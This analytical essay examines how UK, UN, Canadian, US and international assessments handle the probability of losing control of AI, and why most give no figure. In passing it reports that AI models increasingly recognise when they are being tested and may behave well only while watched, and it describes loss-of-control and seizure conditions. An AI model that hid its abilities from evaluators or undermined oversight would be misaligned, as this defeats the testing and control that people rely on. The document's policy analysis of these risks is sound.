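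The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after the Conservatives had lost power to Labour. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the debate, which Baroness Stowell opened. Lord Strasburger was "deeply worried" by the "breakneck pace" of development and by the lack of meaningful regulation outside the EU. He reminded peers that the committee had found risks "from minor through to catastrophic". Those are the lowest and highest labels in the harm table, and they describe severity rather than probability.

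### How the National Risk Register scores a hazard

Officials already had a method for the task the committee found hard. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers 89 risks, from wildfires to attacks on NATO allies. For each risk, the responsible department works with experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the government defines as the "worst plausible manifestation" of the risk after officials set aside highly unlikely variations. The scenario gives hospitals, councils and emergency services something definite to plan for, but it isn't a forecast.

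The department then estimates the percentage chance that the scenario will occur at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. Officials use data, modelling and expert analysis for hazards such as storms. For attacks, they combine assessments of the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage.

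The percentage becomes a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The top score starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely. This scale suits rare disasters much better than the yardstick does. It divides the yardstick's "remote chance" into three bands, so a one-in-a-million risk scores 1 and a one-in-25 risk scores 3.

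Officials score severity from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine these into an overall impact score. They plot likelihood and impact on a grid, with a confidence rating and lines showing the uncertainty. The likelihood axis mixes time spans, so a terrorist attack with a 5% chance of happening within two years would sit at the same point as an accident with a 5% chance over five years. If the danger stays constant, the attack's chance over five years is about 12%.

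The method doesn't require a long run of past events. The 2025 register plots large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, though nobody can estimate the chance of either by counting past cases. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic, with a 5 to 25% chance. If the Lords committee's "not likely" had meant "unlikely" on the yardstick, 25 to 35%, an AI catastrophe would have scored higher for likelihood than the pandemic. The committee can hardly have intended this, since it also wrote that there was "no cause for panic".

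### Why AI counts as a chronic risk

The 2025 register covers 89 risks but has no separate entry for AI. Since 2023, the government has limited the register to acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. It classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, meaning a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks elsewhere.

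The government gives two reasons for the split. Emergency planners find a list of acute events easier to use, and traditional assessments based on probability work less well for chronic risks because these are "systemic and enduring". The second reason makes sense for AI as a general development, because AI, like an ageing population, is already here and there is no likelihood to estimate.

Classifying AI as a chronic risk is a weaker reason for having no estimate of a particular AI disaster. Climate change is a chronic risk too, but the register still scores the floods, heatwaves and wildfires that it makes more likely. If engineers lost control of an AI system and could not shut it down, that event would also need an emergency response. The government comes close to conceding this in the 2025 register, where it says that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks".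 Its examples are misinformation and lost economic competitiveness.

To add such an incident, officials would need to agree on a scenario and decide whether loss of control counts as an accident or an attack. The assessment periods of two and five years may also be too short for the dangers that worry people most. The method for attacks might fit well, because the 2023 discussion paper's two conditions for an AI system seizing control, disposition and ability, closely resemble the intent, capability and vulnerability that officials already assess for terrorists. A low probability needn't keep the scenario out, because the bottom band covers risks below 0.2%.

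In July 2025 the UK government published a separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and GO-Science developed the method, which relies on workshops about possible futures and on maps of how risks affect one another. The analysis "is not about predicting the future", and it doesn't score likelihood.

The chapter on AI deals with the most capable models. It covers bias, fraud, job losses, disinformation and an international arms race, and includes a diagram stating that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". It doesn't mention loss of control. The chapter cites GO-Science's 2023 paper for what AI systems can do, but not for its warning about an existential threat.

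The method may have encouraged this omission. In the same document, the government advises organisations that run their own workshops to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. This is good advice for planning a workforce or a supply chain, but when a risk matters almost entirely because of its worst outcomes, it steers people away from what they most need to examine.

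### The 2026 register and ministers' statements

The government published the next edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. The accompanying guide counts 95 risks and still lists AI as a chronic risk. The new edition adds three technology risks, none of which is a loss-of-control scenario: a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and two risks to data infrastructure, one from a cyber attack and one from other disruption.

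AI does now affect the scores of other risks. Whenever officials update the register, the departments responsible must show how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. For example, the guide says AI automates cyber attacks, making them faster and easier to launch. The trade publication Defence Online (2026) also described the new edition as a response to AI's effect on how sophisticated and widespread these attacks are. Officials can therefore raise the likelihood score for a cyber attack because of AI, but the register has no entry for the chance that people lose control of an AI system.

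In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of the risk register would include loss of control. In the Cabinet Office's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not say whether it would. He replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He added that the technology department's AI Risk Register "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios", but gave no likelihood for them.

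Jarvis had used the word "likely" loosely a few months earlier. *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025), another written answer, described the events in the National Risk Register as "likely to occur over the next two-five years". On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance, but the register describes all its risks as relatively improbable, and many have less than a 5% chance.

Parliament's researchers at the House of Lords Library give no probability for loss of control in their briefing on autonomous AI. They write that experts have identified theoretical pathways to it but that "it is uncertain how likely or impactful this risk may be".

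Officials may nevertheless have an estimate. Donelan said in 2024 that the AI Risk Register would be consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, in which every scenario receives a percentage and a score. If the technology department followed that approach, its loss-of-control scenarios also have likelihood scores, which the government has chosen not to give to Parliament.

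## The International AI Safety Report: describing disagreement and giving no figure

The UK government also helped start an assessment of AI risk that it does not control. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the EU, the UN and the attending countries agreed to support a shared scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and two short updates in late 2025. The interim version and both full reports describe how people might lose control of AI systems, but none gives a probability for it.

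### Who writes the report and under what rules

The writers are mostly academics and researchers at non-profit institutes, and they have the final say over the text. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the UK government for agreeing that they should have "complete independence", although the government's AI Safety Institute hosts the secretariat. The number of contributors, including advisers, grew from 75 for the interim report to more than 100 for the 2026 edition.

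Governments and international bodies take part by nominating members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN did so for the interim report. China has had a nominee every time. The United States had one in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 edition's list.

Panel members comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. For the interim report, Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus among the members and offered to print any remaining objections. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, took up the offer. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. The 2026 edition describes a narrower role, in which the panel "provided technical feedback only".

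The contributors include people with very different views on the risk of AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano, whose estimate of a "50-50 chance of doom" had made the news a year earlier, was a senior adviser on the interim report. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was also a senior adviser. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both full reports, have argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

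The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies. The interim report leaves it to policymakers to balance opportunities against risks, and to judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" when a risk is ambiguous. The report could still give a probability without recommending a policy, because how likely an event is and what to do about it are separate questions. Two ministers who both accept a figure of 5% may still disagree about whether to regulate.

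### How the wording on loss of control has changed

The interim report defines loss of control as a situation in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. (An agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision.) The writers then sort expert opinion into three groups, and later editions keep the same basic sentence while changing the words in it:

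| Edition | Least worried | In between | Most worried | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "implausible" | "low-likelihood", but severe enough to consider | "likely" | None |
| January 2025 | "implausible" | "modest-likelihood", but severe enough to warrant attention | "likely to occur" | "the next several years", in the summary |
| February 2026 | "implausible" | No separate group | "sufficiently likely that they merit attention", given the severity | None |

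*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives no reason for the change from "low" to "modest". The change suggests that the middle group had become more worried about loss of control. But the executive summary of that edition also adds a time limit of several years, which should make the event less probable. Either opinion had moved a good deal in eight months, or whoever revised the sentence had no particular probability in mind.

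The 2026 edition no longer mentions the experts who think loss of control is likely. They may still be in the second group, those who think the risk merits attention, but that group presumably includes both people who put the chance at 70% and people who put it at 1%. The description of expert opinion became milder in a year when, according to the report, AI models got better at planning and at undermining oversight.

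The definition also became stricter between the two full reports, so the two editions describe opinion about slightly different events. The executive summary of the 2026 edition keeps the older phrase, "no clear path to regaining control".

Bengio and colleagues explain the disagreement better than the earlier editions did. They trace it to what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Some doubters believe that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, while others believe that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A minister can act on this distinction, because the second group is relying on safeguards that somebody has to build.

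One sentence is almost the same in both full reports. Policymakers must prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

The International AI Safety Report gives its own view more readily when it discusses the present. In 2024 it judged that the risk of losing control of the systems then known "appears negligible". In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, it said that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. The 2025 edition also makes a conditional forecast. If AI progress is extremely rapid, it is impossible to rule out that systems will gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years, and if progress is slower, this is "unlikely". The report therefore makes some judgements of likelihood, but not an overall one about the future.

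### Stated reasons and likely ones

None of the three sections on loss of control includes a probability or a statement that one was deliberately withheld. Several difficulties described in the reports, mostly in the interim one, would explain the omission.

The International AI Safety Report said in 2024 that the disagreement is hard to resolve because there is "not yet an agreed-upon methodology" for assessing how likely loss of control is. It also pointed to a lack of research. Expert opinion can offer "alternative guidance", it said, "but it cannot replace research".

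This warning is sound. A hundred experts who have read the same few papers don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence, and readers could easily mistake the median of their guesses for a measurement. But the warning is about how much expert opinion is worth, and the report still uses expert opinion. "Some consider it likely" also reports expert opinion, but less precisely. If opinion deserves little weight, the report could say so just as easily when giving a figure as when using a word like "likely."

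The introduction to the interim report comes closer to a general policy. Scientific consensus on the risks is "still being forged", so in many cases the writers offer a snapshot of what scientists agree and disagree about instead of confident views. They also promise to cite only high-quality sources, which they expect to describe their methods and limitations clearly. A number given in a podcast would fail this test. The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is harder to exclude because its questions are published, and it would seem to belong in a snapshot of scientific opinion. None of the three sections on loss of control mentions the survey's median of 5%.

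The 2025 International AI Safety Report calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" compared with other AI risks, and suggests that this is partly because the evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate. That difficulty explains why experts' estimates differ, but not why the report omits them.

Other reasons are plausible, though the report doesn't give them. Contributors who can't agree on a figure can still agree to say that they disagree. Those who regard such figures as meaningless might have refused to endorse one. A figure would also have been awkward for some of the governments involved. If a minister's own nominee had helped produce an estimate of 5%, the minister would have had to explain what the government was doing about it. Seoighe's complaint shows that at least one nominee worried about how the language would affect policymakers, but he objected to the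 tone, not to any figure, and the writers had the right to overrule him.

The International AI Safety Report now seems to treat the missing estimates as a gap. The 2026 edition lists "uncertainty estimation" about future capabilities and behaviour among the things that research on loss of control lacks. Its chapter on risk management describes methods that could help to fill the gap, including forecasting, probabilistic risk assessment and the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires. According to the report, researchers have already adapted probabilistic risk assessment to advanced AI. The report doesn't apply any of these methods to loss of control, which fits its role of synthesising other people's research.

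### The evidence dilemma

Since January 2025, the International AI Safety Report has used what it calls the evidence dilemma to argue for taking uncertain risks seriously. AI systems can improve quickly, sometimes in sudden leaps, while evidence about the harm they may do takes time to collect. A government that acts early may therefore impose useless or even harmful measures, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may have too little time to prepare. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has described a similar problem, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

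The 2025 edition applies this to loss of control. If the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take a lot of work in advance, both on technical safety problems and on governments' ability to test and oversee AI. If progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly behave well only while someone is watching, there might be no time left for that work once the danger is obvious. But preparation costs money, and the risk may never materialise. The report leaves the choice to policymakers.

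This argument, like Rishi Sunak's case for acting on unlikely but extreme risks, does not depend on an exact probability. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% can both accept that waiting is risky.

It has the same weakness when the precautions are expensive. On a simple expected-value view, preparing is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm without preparation, *r* is the share of that probability that preparation removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. If a $1 billion programme would remove a tenth of the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it pays for itself when *p* is above 0.1%. Most people who take the subject seriously would accept that. If the preparation costs $500 billion, because it means holding back useful products, then *p* has to be above 50%. The experts whom the writers call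 "some" and "others" would give opposite answers about the expensive programme.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report notes that companies and governments are developing early warning systems, some of which trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. A rule of the form "if a model can do this, then take these precautions" lets them postpone estimating how likely dangerous models are, because the rule applies only once a model is found to have the capability.

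But someone has to decide where to set the trigger, and that requires a judgement about probability. Bengio and colleagues write that it is hard to say at what point a model would be "sufficiently likely to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation". A trigger also works only if tests detect the ability in question. The same edition reports that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. An early warning system that can miss dangers leaves policymakers with a version of the original dilemma, because the absence of a warning might mean that there is no danger or that the tests missed it.

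### Where the numbers stop

The writers are not shy of numbers in general. The 2026 edition is full of them:

| Subject | Figure in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Harm that people report | 2.2% of respondents in 10 countries said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent |
| Test results | One model beat 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures |
| Trends | The length of software task that AI agents can finish doubled about every seven months |
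| Effects on work | General-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies |
| Forecasts of AI's abilities | A 50% chance that models would score 75% on a set of hard mathematics problems by 2030 |
| Forecasts of the pace of progress | A 20% or an 8% chance of a dramatic acceleration, depending on who answered |
| AI-assisted biological attack | No probability |
| Loss of control | No probability |

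The International AI Safety Report includes opinions as well as measurements. The first few rows are measurements, but the two forecasts are subjective probabilities. They come from work by the Forecasting Research Institute and from a pilot study on the speed of AI progress.

In the pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with good records on other questions. Estimates reportedly rose to 18% if AI does better than human researchers on projects that take a month. This must refer to the superforecasters, because the experts' median was already 20%.

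Unlike the passage on loss of control, these two sentences define an event, identify the groups that disagree, give the size of the gap between them and describe a development that would change the answer. They do this briefly and without hiding the uncertainty. The subject was no easier to measure than loss of control, since nobody has a record of past accelerations in AI research to count.

The mathematics forecast also shows that a published number can be checked against later results. The forecast covered undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark that mathematicians wrote to be difficult for AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The forecasters had been much too cautious, so readers can trust their next forecast of AI progress a little less. Readers won't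 be able to check in the same way whether the people who called loss of control "implausible" in 2024 were right, because those people gave neither a probability nor a date.

The writers also had the ingredients for a rough upper limit. They had said in 2025 that without extremely rapid progress, AI was unlikely to gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years. In 2026 they printed a probability for something close to extremely rapid progress. The chance that AI gains these abilities in that time can't be higher than

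P(rapid) + P(not rapid) × P(abilities, given not rapid)

The limit depends largely on the meaning of "unlikely", which is undefined. If the experts' 20% is right, the limit is 24% when "unlikely" means 5% and 44% when it means 30%, the middle of its band on the UK's probability yardstick. The chance of losing control would be lower in both cases, since the systems would also have to use their abilities against people. The two editions define rapid progress slightly differently, so nobody should quote these results as estimates.

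The 2026 edition also contains four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible and says that experts have reached little consensus on which is most likely. Like the UK's Government Office for Science, it attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Here a reader can at least compare the last scenario with the forecasters' 8% and 20%, although the acceleration in the pilot study is a different event.

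### What the practice gains and what it hides

There are good arguments for leaving a figure out of the International AI Safety Report. Nominees from China, Europe, Africa and the Gulf have all reviewed the report, which gives governments a common set of facts to argue from, and that might have been lost if it had included a number. Journalists would have put the number in the headline, as they did with Christiano's, and few readers would have reached the evidence behind it. Any single figure would also have depended on which experts took part. If 90 experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, five at 5% and five at 60%, the average is about 3%, an estimate none of them gave.

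The interim report says that views on these risks often differ because people expect society to respond differently. An expert who trusts governments to regulate AI well may give a low probability, and one who doesn't may give a high one, even if they agree about the technology. If a minister read the low figure and put less effort into regulation, the reason for the low figure would no longer hold. A report can avoid this problem by explaining what the experts are assuming instead of giving only a percentage.

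These are good arguments against giving a single unexplained figure, but they are weaker against printing the spread of estimates with the assumptions behind them, as the report did for the pace of progress. The contributors wouldn't have to agree on a number, and a headline writer would find it hard to present "8% or 20%, depending on whom you ask" as a firm prediction.

The phrase "experts disagree" doesn't show how far apart the experts are or how many hold each view. If the groups among the 100 experts above were reversed, so that five said 0.1%, five said 5% and 90 said 60%, the median would rise from 0.1% to 60%. The 2025 sentence, in which some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely and some are in between, would describe both cases equally well. A government might fund some research and wait if it knew it was in the first case, but it would have reason to treat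 AI as an emergency if it knew it was in the second.

The two groups in the 2026 sentence may also overlap, like those in the UK's discussion paper. Whether a risk is "sufficiently likely" to merit attention depends partly on how bad the outcome would be and how much effort that attention would take, so the experts may disagree only about how likely a disaster must be before policymakers should spend time on it.

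Bengio set a higher standard in his foreword to the interim report, which promised to treat disagreement with "intellectual honesty" and spoke of "dissecting these differences". The later editions partly meet this standard by explaining why experts differ. In a note at the end of the interim report, he also said that the next one should give "more nuanced and concise assessments" of the state of the science. The assessment of how likely loss of control is did become more concise, but it lost a distinction.

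The forecasts in the 2026 edition come closest to a reply. Bengio writes in the foreword that the team included "more specific scenarios and forecasts" to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes despite the uncertainty. This is the usual argument for stating subjective probabilities, and it applies to harms as well as to capabilities. The forecasts in the report cover mathematics problems, electricity use and the speed of research. To include a comparable range for loss of control, the report would have needed a study that asked a defined group of experts how likely it is and published the spread of their answers.

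## Official studies that polled or scored experts

In 2024 the UN and the Canadian government each surveyed hundreds of experts about AI and published the spread or ranking of the answers. The UN asked how worried the experts were, and Canada asked them to score likelihood from 1 to 5. Neither asked for probabilities, although readers can easily mistake the results for them. The US government commissioned an assessment of global catastrophes that gives figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes but not for AI.

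### The UN's poll of 348 experts

The poll appears in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body the Secretary-General convened to recommend how countries should govern AI together. The Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the poll from 13 to 25 May 2024. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries and answered in a personal capacity. About half were from Western Europe, North America and a few allied countries, and 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

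The main question asked for their level of concern that harms from AI, existing or new, would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". The scale ran from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), and 71% chose 4 or 5. The respondents then rated 14 areas of harm in the same way. These are the top two results and the bottom two:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
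|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems, such as flash crashes | 38% |

Respondents' views on unintended autonomous actions varied widely. About 16% were very concerned, and 14% were not concerned at all. The average rating was 2.95 in the Western group and 3.28 among everyone else.

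These answers don't show that the experts thought loss of control was improbable. The 18 months ended in November 2025, so an expert who expected a disaster in 2035 could truthfully answer "not concerned". The question was also about harms getting worse, which is easier to imagine for disinformation, a familiar problem, than for something that has never happened. The category covered deceptive behaviour by a single AI agent as well as loss of control, so a worried expert could have had either in mind.

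The envoy's office invited people from its own and the advisory body's networks, then added others whom early respondents recommended, especially in regions that such discussions often leave out. The sample was not random, so nobody knows how well it represents AI experts in general, though the United Nations calls it a "strong, balanced global sample". The charts give the average for the main question as 3.98 in one place and 3.93 in another, and the published percentages work out at about 3.89, but these differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

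The advisory body called the poll a snapshot of "risk perceptions" and didn't claim to have measured likelihood. It used the differences in answers between regions and between men and women to argue that a wide range of people should help decide which risks matter. It called trying to list every AI risk a "fool's errand" and preferred to ask who would be harmed, which a poll about concern suits well enough.

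### Canada's "Artificial intelligence runs wild"

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), by the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, describes 35 disruptions that might affect the country, from ecosystem collapse to civil war in the United States. Survey respondents rated the likelihood and impact of each disruption "on a scale of 1-5 (1 being low, 5 being high)". They were also asked in how many years it could occur. The government later gave Parliament the wording of the survey, which is reproduced on openparliament.ca.

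Policy Horizons sent the survey to about 2,000 people in its network of experts, chosen for their knowledge of at least one of the subjects covered. Of the 491 who replied, 258 worked for the Canadian government. Policy Horizons asked everyone to rate the whole list, so many of those who scored AI presumably specialized in something else, such as health or housing.

"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth of the 35 disruptions for likelihood and impact combined. It ranked tenth for likelihood alone and outside the top ten for impact. On average, respondents thought it could happen in about six years. The title suggests loss of control, but the description is much milder. It says that AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society "cannot keep up", and most people don't understand where and how others are using it. Much of that was arguably true when the survey went out. A minister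 who saw only the ranking might think that 500 experts had put an AI takeover among the ten most likely disruptions facing Canada.

The likelihood question had no deadline, and the timing question capped answers at ten years. Respondents who thought a disruption was ten or more years away had to select 10, so the average could reach ten years only if every respondent chose that answer. Policy Horizons reports that none of the 35 disruptions was expected in ten or more years, but the scale made that result almost inevitable.

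Policy Horizons Canada calls its futures plausible and "neither a forecast nor a commentary on current policies". It also didn't fully trust the scores, warning that people may rate a disaster as improbable because they find it too difficult to imagine or prepare for. It lists eight disruptions that it says deserve more thought than the survey results suggest. The list includes a world war but not AI. Its later *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents four scenarios, which it also says are not predictions.

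### Why a rating or a share is not a probability

Someone who rates the likelihood of one disruption as 4 out of 5 and another as 2 thinks the first is more likely, but not necessarily twice as likely. Ratings can stand for percentages if the scale's designer specifies a percentage range for each one. In the UK's National Risk Register, for example, a likelihood score of 3 for an accident means a 1 to 5% chance within five years. The Canadian survey doesn't assign percentages to its ratings.

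Here are two ways in which respondents might have understood that scale:

| Rating | Cautious reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 90% |

The instruction that 1 is low and 5 is high fits two readings of the scale. A 3 means a 1% chance under one reading and a 50% chance under the other. Respondents to the same survey may have used different readings.

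Averaging makes this worse because it can also rank disruptions in the wrong order. Suppose every respondent gives disruption A a 3, while 55% give disruption B a 1 and 45% give it a 5. A averages 3 and B averages 2.8, so A ranks higher. That ranking is correct on the generous reading, where the average probability is 50% for A and 46% for B. On the cautious reading, the average probability is 1% for A and 9% for B, so B should rank higher.

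The UN's ratings are one step further from probabilities because they measure concern, which depends on more than likelihood. An expert might be very concerned about a 1% chance of losing control of AI and only slightly concerned about a 90% chance of more copyright disputes. To infer a probability from a rating, a reader would need to know how bad the expert thinks the harm would be and how easily that expert worries.

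A share of respondents is different again, because it counts people. If 71% of experts are concerned, that doesn't mean the chance of harm is 71%. In a group of experts who all put the chance of a disaster at 5%, the share who are concerned would be 100% if they all start to worry at 1% and zero if they all start at 10%, even though their estimate of the danger is the same.

ABC 17 News reports that 42% of chief executives surveyed at the Yale CEO Summit in 2023 said AI has the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. This figure is easy to misread. A chief executive who puts the chance at one in a thousand could still agree with that statement, so we can infer very little from the figure about how likely any of them thought it was.

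A share of respondents can give some information about probabilities if the question states a threshold. If 42% of the executives had said that the chance was above 10%, the median estimate would have been 10% or lower. That still wouldn't show whether the executives' opinions were accurate. But neither the UN nor Policy Horizons named a threshold, and none can be calculated from their results.

### RAND on AI and asteroids

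The US Congress wanted likelihoods from the risk assessment it required in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the assessment, which covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the Act's definitions. An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk is a risk serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization". The second definition has no minimum number of deaths.

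The department gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the published research and did not poll experts. (Anu Narayanan of RAND is not the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.) They note that their results don't necessarily reflect the department's views. The act called for estimates of likelihood where these were reasonably feasible and credible, and their summary gives the following:

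| Danger | Likelihood in the RAND summary | Chance in 100 years, calculated from it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide, able to devastate a city | Once in about 100 years | 63% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres wide, able to devastate a country | Once in about 100,000 years | 0.1% |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide, able to devastate the whole world | Once in about 10 million years | 0.001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.0067% a year | 0.7% |
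| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Not applicable |
| Catastrophe enabled by AI | "Deeply uncertain" | None |

The last column assumes that the danger stays constant. For a small asteroid, the chance of avoiding an impact is 99% each year, so the chance of avoiding one for 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one impact.

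Scientists can estimate the asteroid figures because rocks preserve a record of large impacts and astronomers can observe the objects that pass near the Earth. Together, these sources show how often asteroids of each size hit, including sizes that no human has seen strike. AI has no such record, and Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and little rigorous modelling that could stand in for it. They add that the likelihood depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI, whereas an asteroid's path is unaffected by people unless somebody tries to deflect it.

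That is a good reason not to give a frequency for AI catastrophes, but a weaker reason to give no figures at all, as the nuclear row shows. Nuclear war also depends on human decisions, and Willis and colleagues print the range of estimates even though they write that its true probability "is not knowable". The range, "negligible to over 80%", gives a planner almost no guidance on the level of risk, but it shows how deeply the forecasters disagree. The summary by Willis and colleagues has no equivalent range for AI, although Katja Grace and colleagues had published their survey of AI researchers that January.

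Willis and colleagues anticipated that readers would expect probabilities, and they devote a section to explaining why they didn't focus on them. Their first reason is that evidence on many of the risks is sparse. For very new or poorly understood risks, they think even a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements "would likely fall short", and they would have low confidence in a probability from any source. Their second reason is that people mostly use probabilities to compare risks, and these six risks arise from such different processes that the comparison would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

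They instead described how each catastrophe might unfold. This separates the parts of the causal chain that researchers understand from those they don't, and shows officials where they could intervene. For AI, the options range from keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions to pausing development until safety protocols exist. Officials would need some idea of the danger to choose among them.

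The first reason supports a low confidence rating, which British intelligence analysts use when evidence is thin. Willis and colleagues write in a footnote that "low confidence is not a proxy for low probability." Readers could easily confuse the two in their table, where "deeply uncertain" appears next to one in 10 million years. The second reason is a fair objection to ranking all six dangers by a single number, but it doesn't explain why only some rows have numbers, since readers will compare the rows anyway.

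The act also called for an assessment of whether each risk would rise or fall over the next decade. Willis and colleagues write in the summary that the uncertainties about AI make it difficult to determine the change "with any confidence", but in the overview of the AI chapter they write that the risks will continue to grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used.

Academic researchers have since tried the kind of procedure that Willis and colleagues doubted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is not an official study, surveyed 272 experts, who rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continued.

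Unlike the UN and Canadian results, this one includes a probability, a deadline and a condition, so other people can dispute it. The experts may be wrong, and the result doesn't give the chance that at least one of the catastrophes occurs. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85%, but if they were 18 descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 10%.

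### Interviews and shortlists

The US State Department commissioned a different kind of study from Gladstone AI, a company that briefs government employees on AI. TIME reports that the company had four people and the federal contract was worth $250,000. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), states on its first page that its views are not those of the department or the government. VentureBeat reports that the work involved conversations with more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity experts and national security officials.

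The researchers who spoke to Gladstone were not a representative sample of their profession. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their own organisations would avoid catastrophe. Such people may know things that outsiders don't. One described a lab that, in the words of Harris and his co-authors, had a "lax approach to safety", and a government would want to know about that whether or not most of the lab's staff agreed. But people who come forward because they are worried can't show how common the worry is, and their average estimate would probably be higher than the field's.

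The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed its Expert Group on AI Futures about future benefits, risks and solutions to help set priorities. The group has seventy members, according to PPC Land, and discussed early results in September 2023 (OECD, *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary*, 2024). The survey, together with research and discussion, produced 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024).

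The group then cut each list to ten. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) presents the results, and its ten priority risks include sophisticated cyberattacks and AI-driven manipulation and fraud. A risk may deserve priority because it is probable, because it would be terrible or because governments could easily reduce it, and readers can't tell from the shortlist which of these applies. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 carry no probabilities, so they don't clarify this either.

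### The UN's scientific panel

The UN advisory body that published the 2024 poll recommended a standing scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. The UN has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair. The UN chose 40 scientists for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

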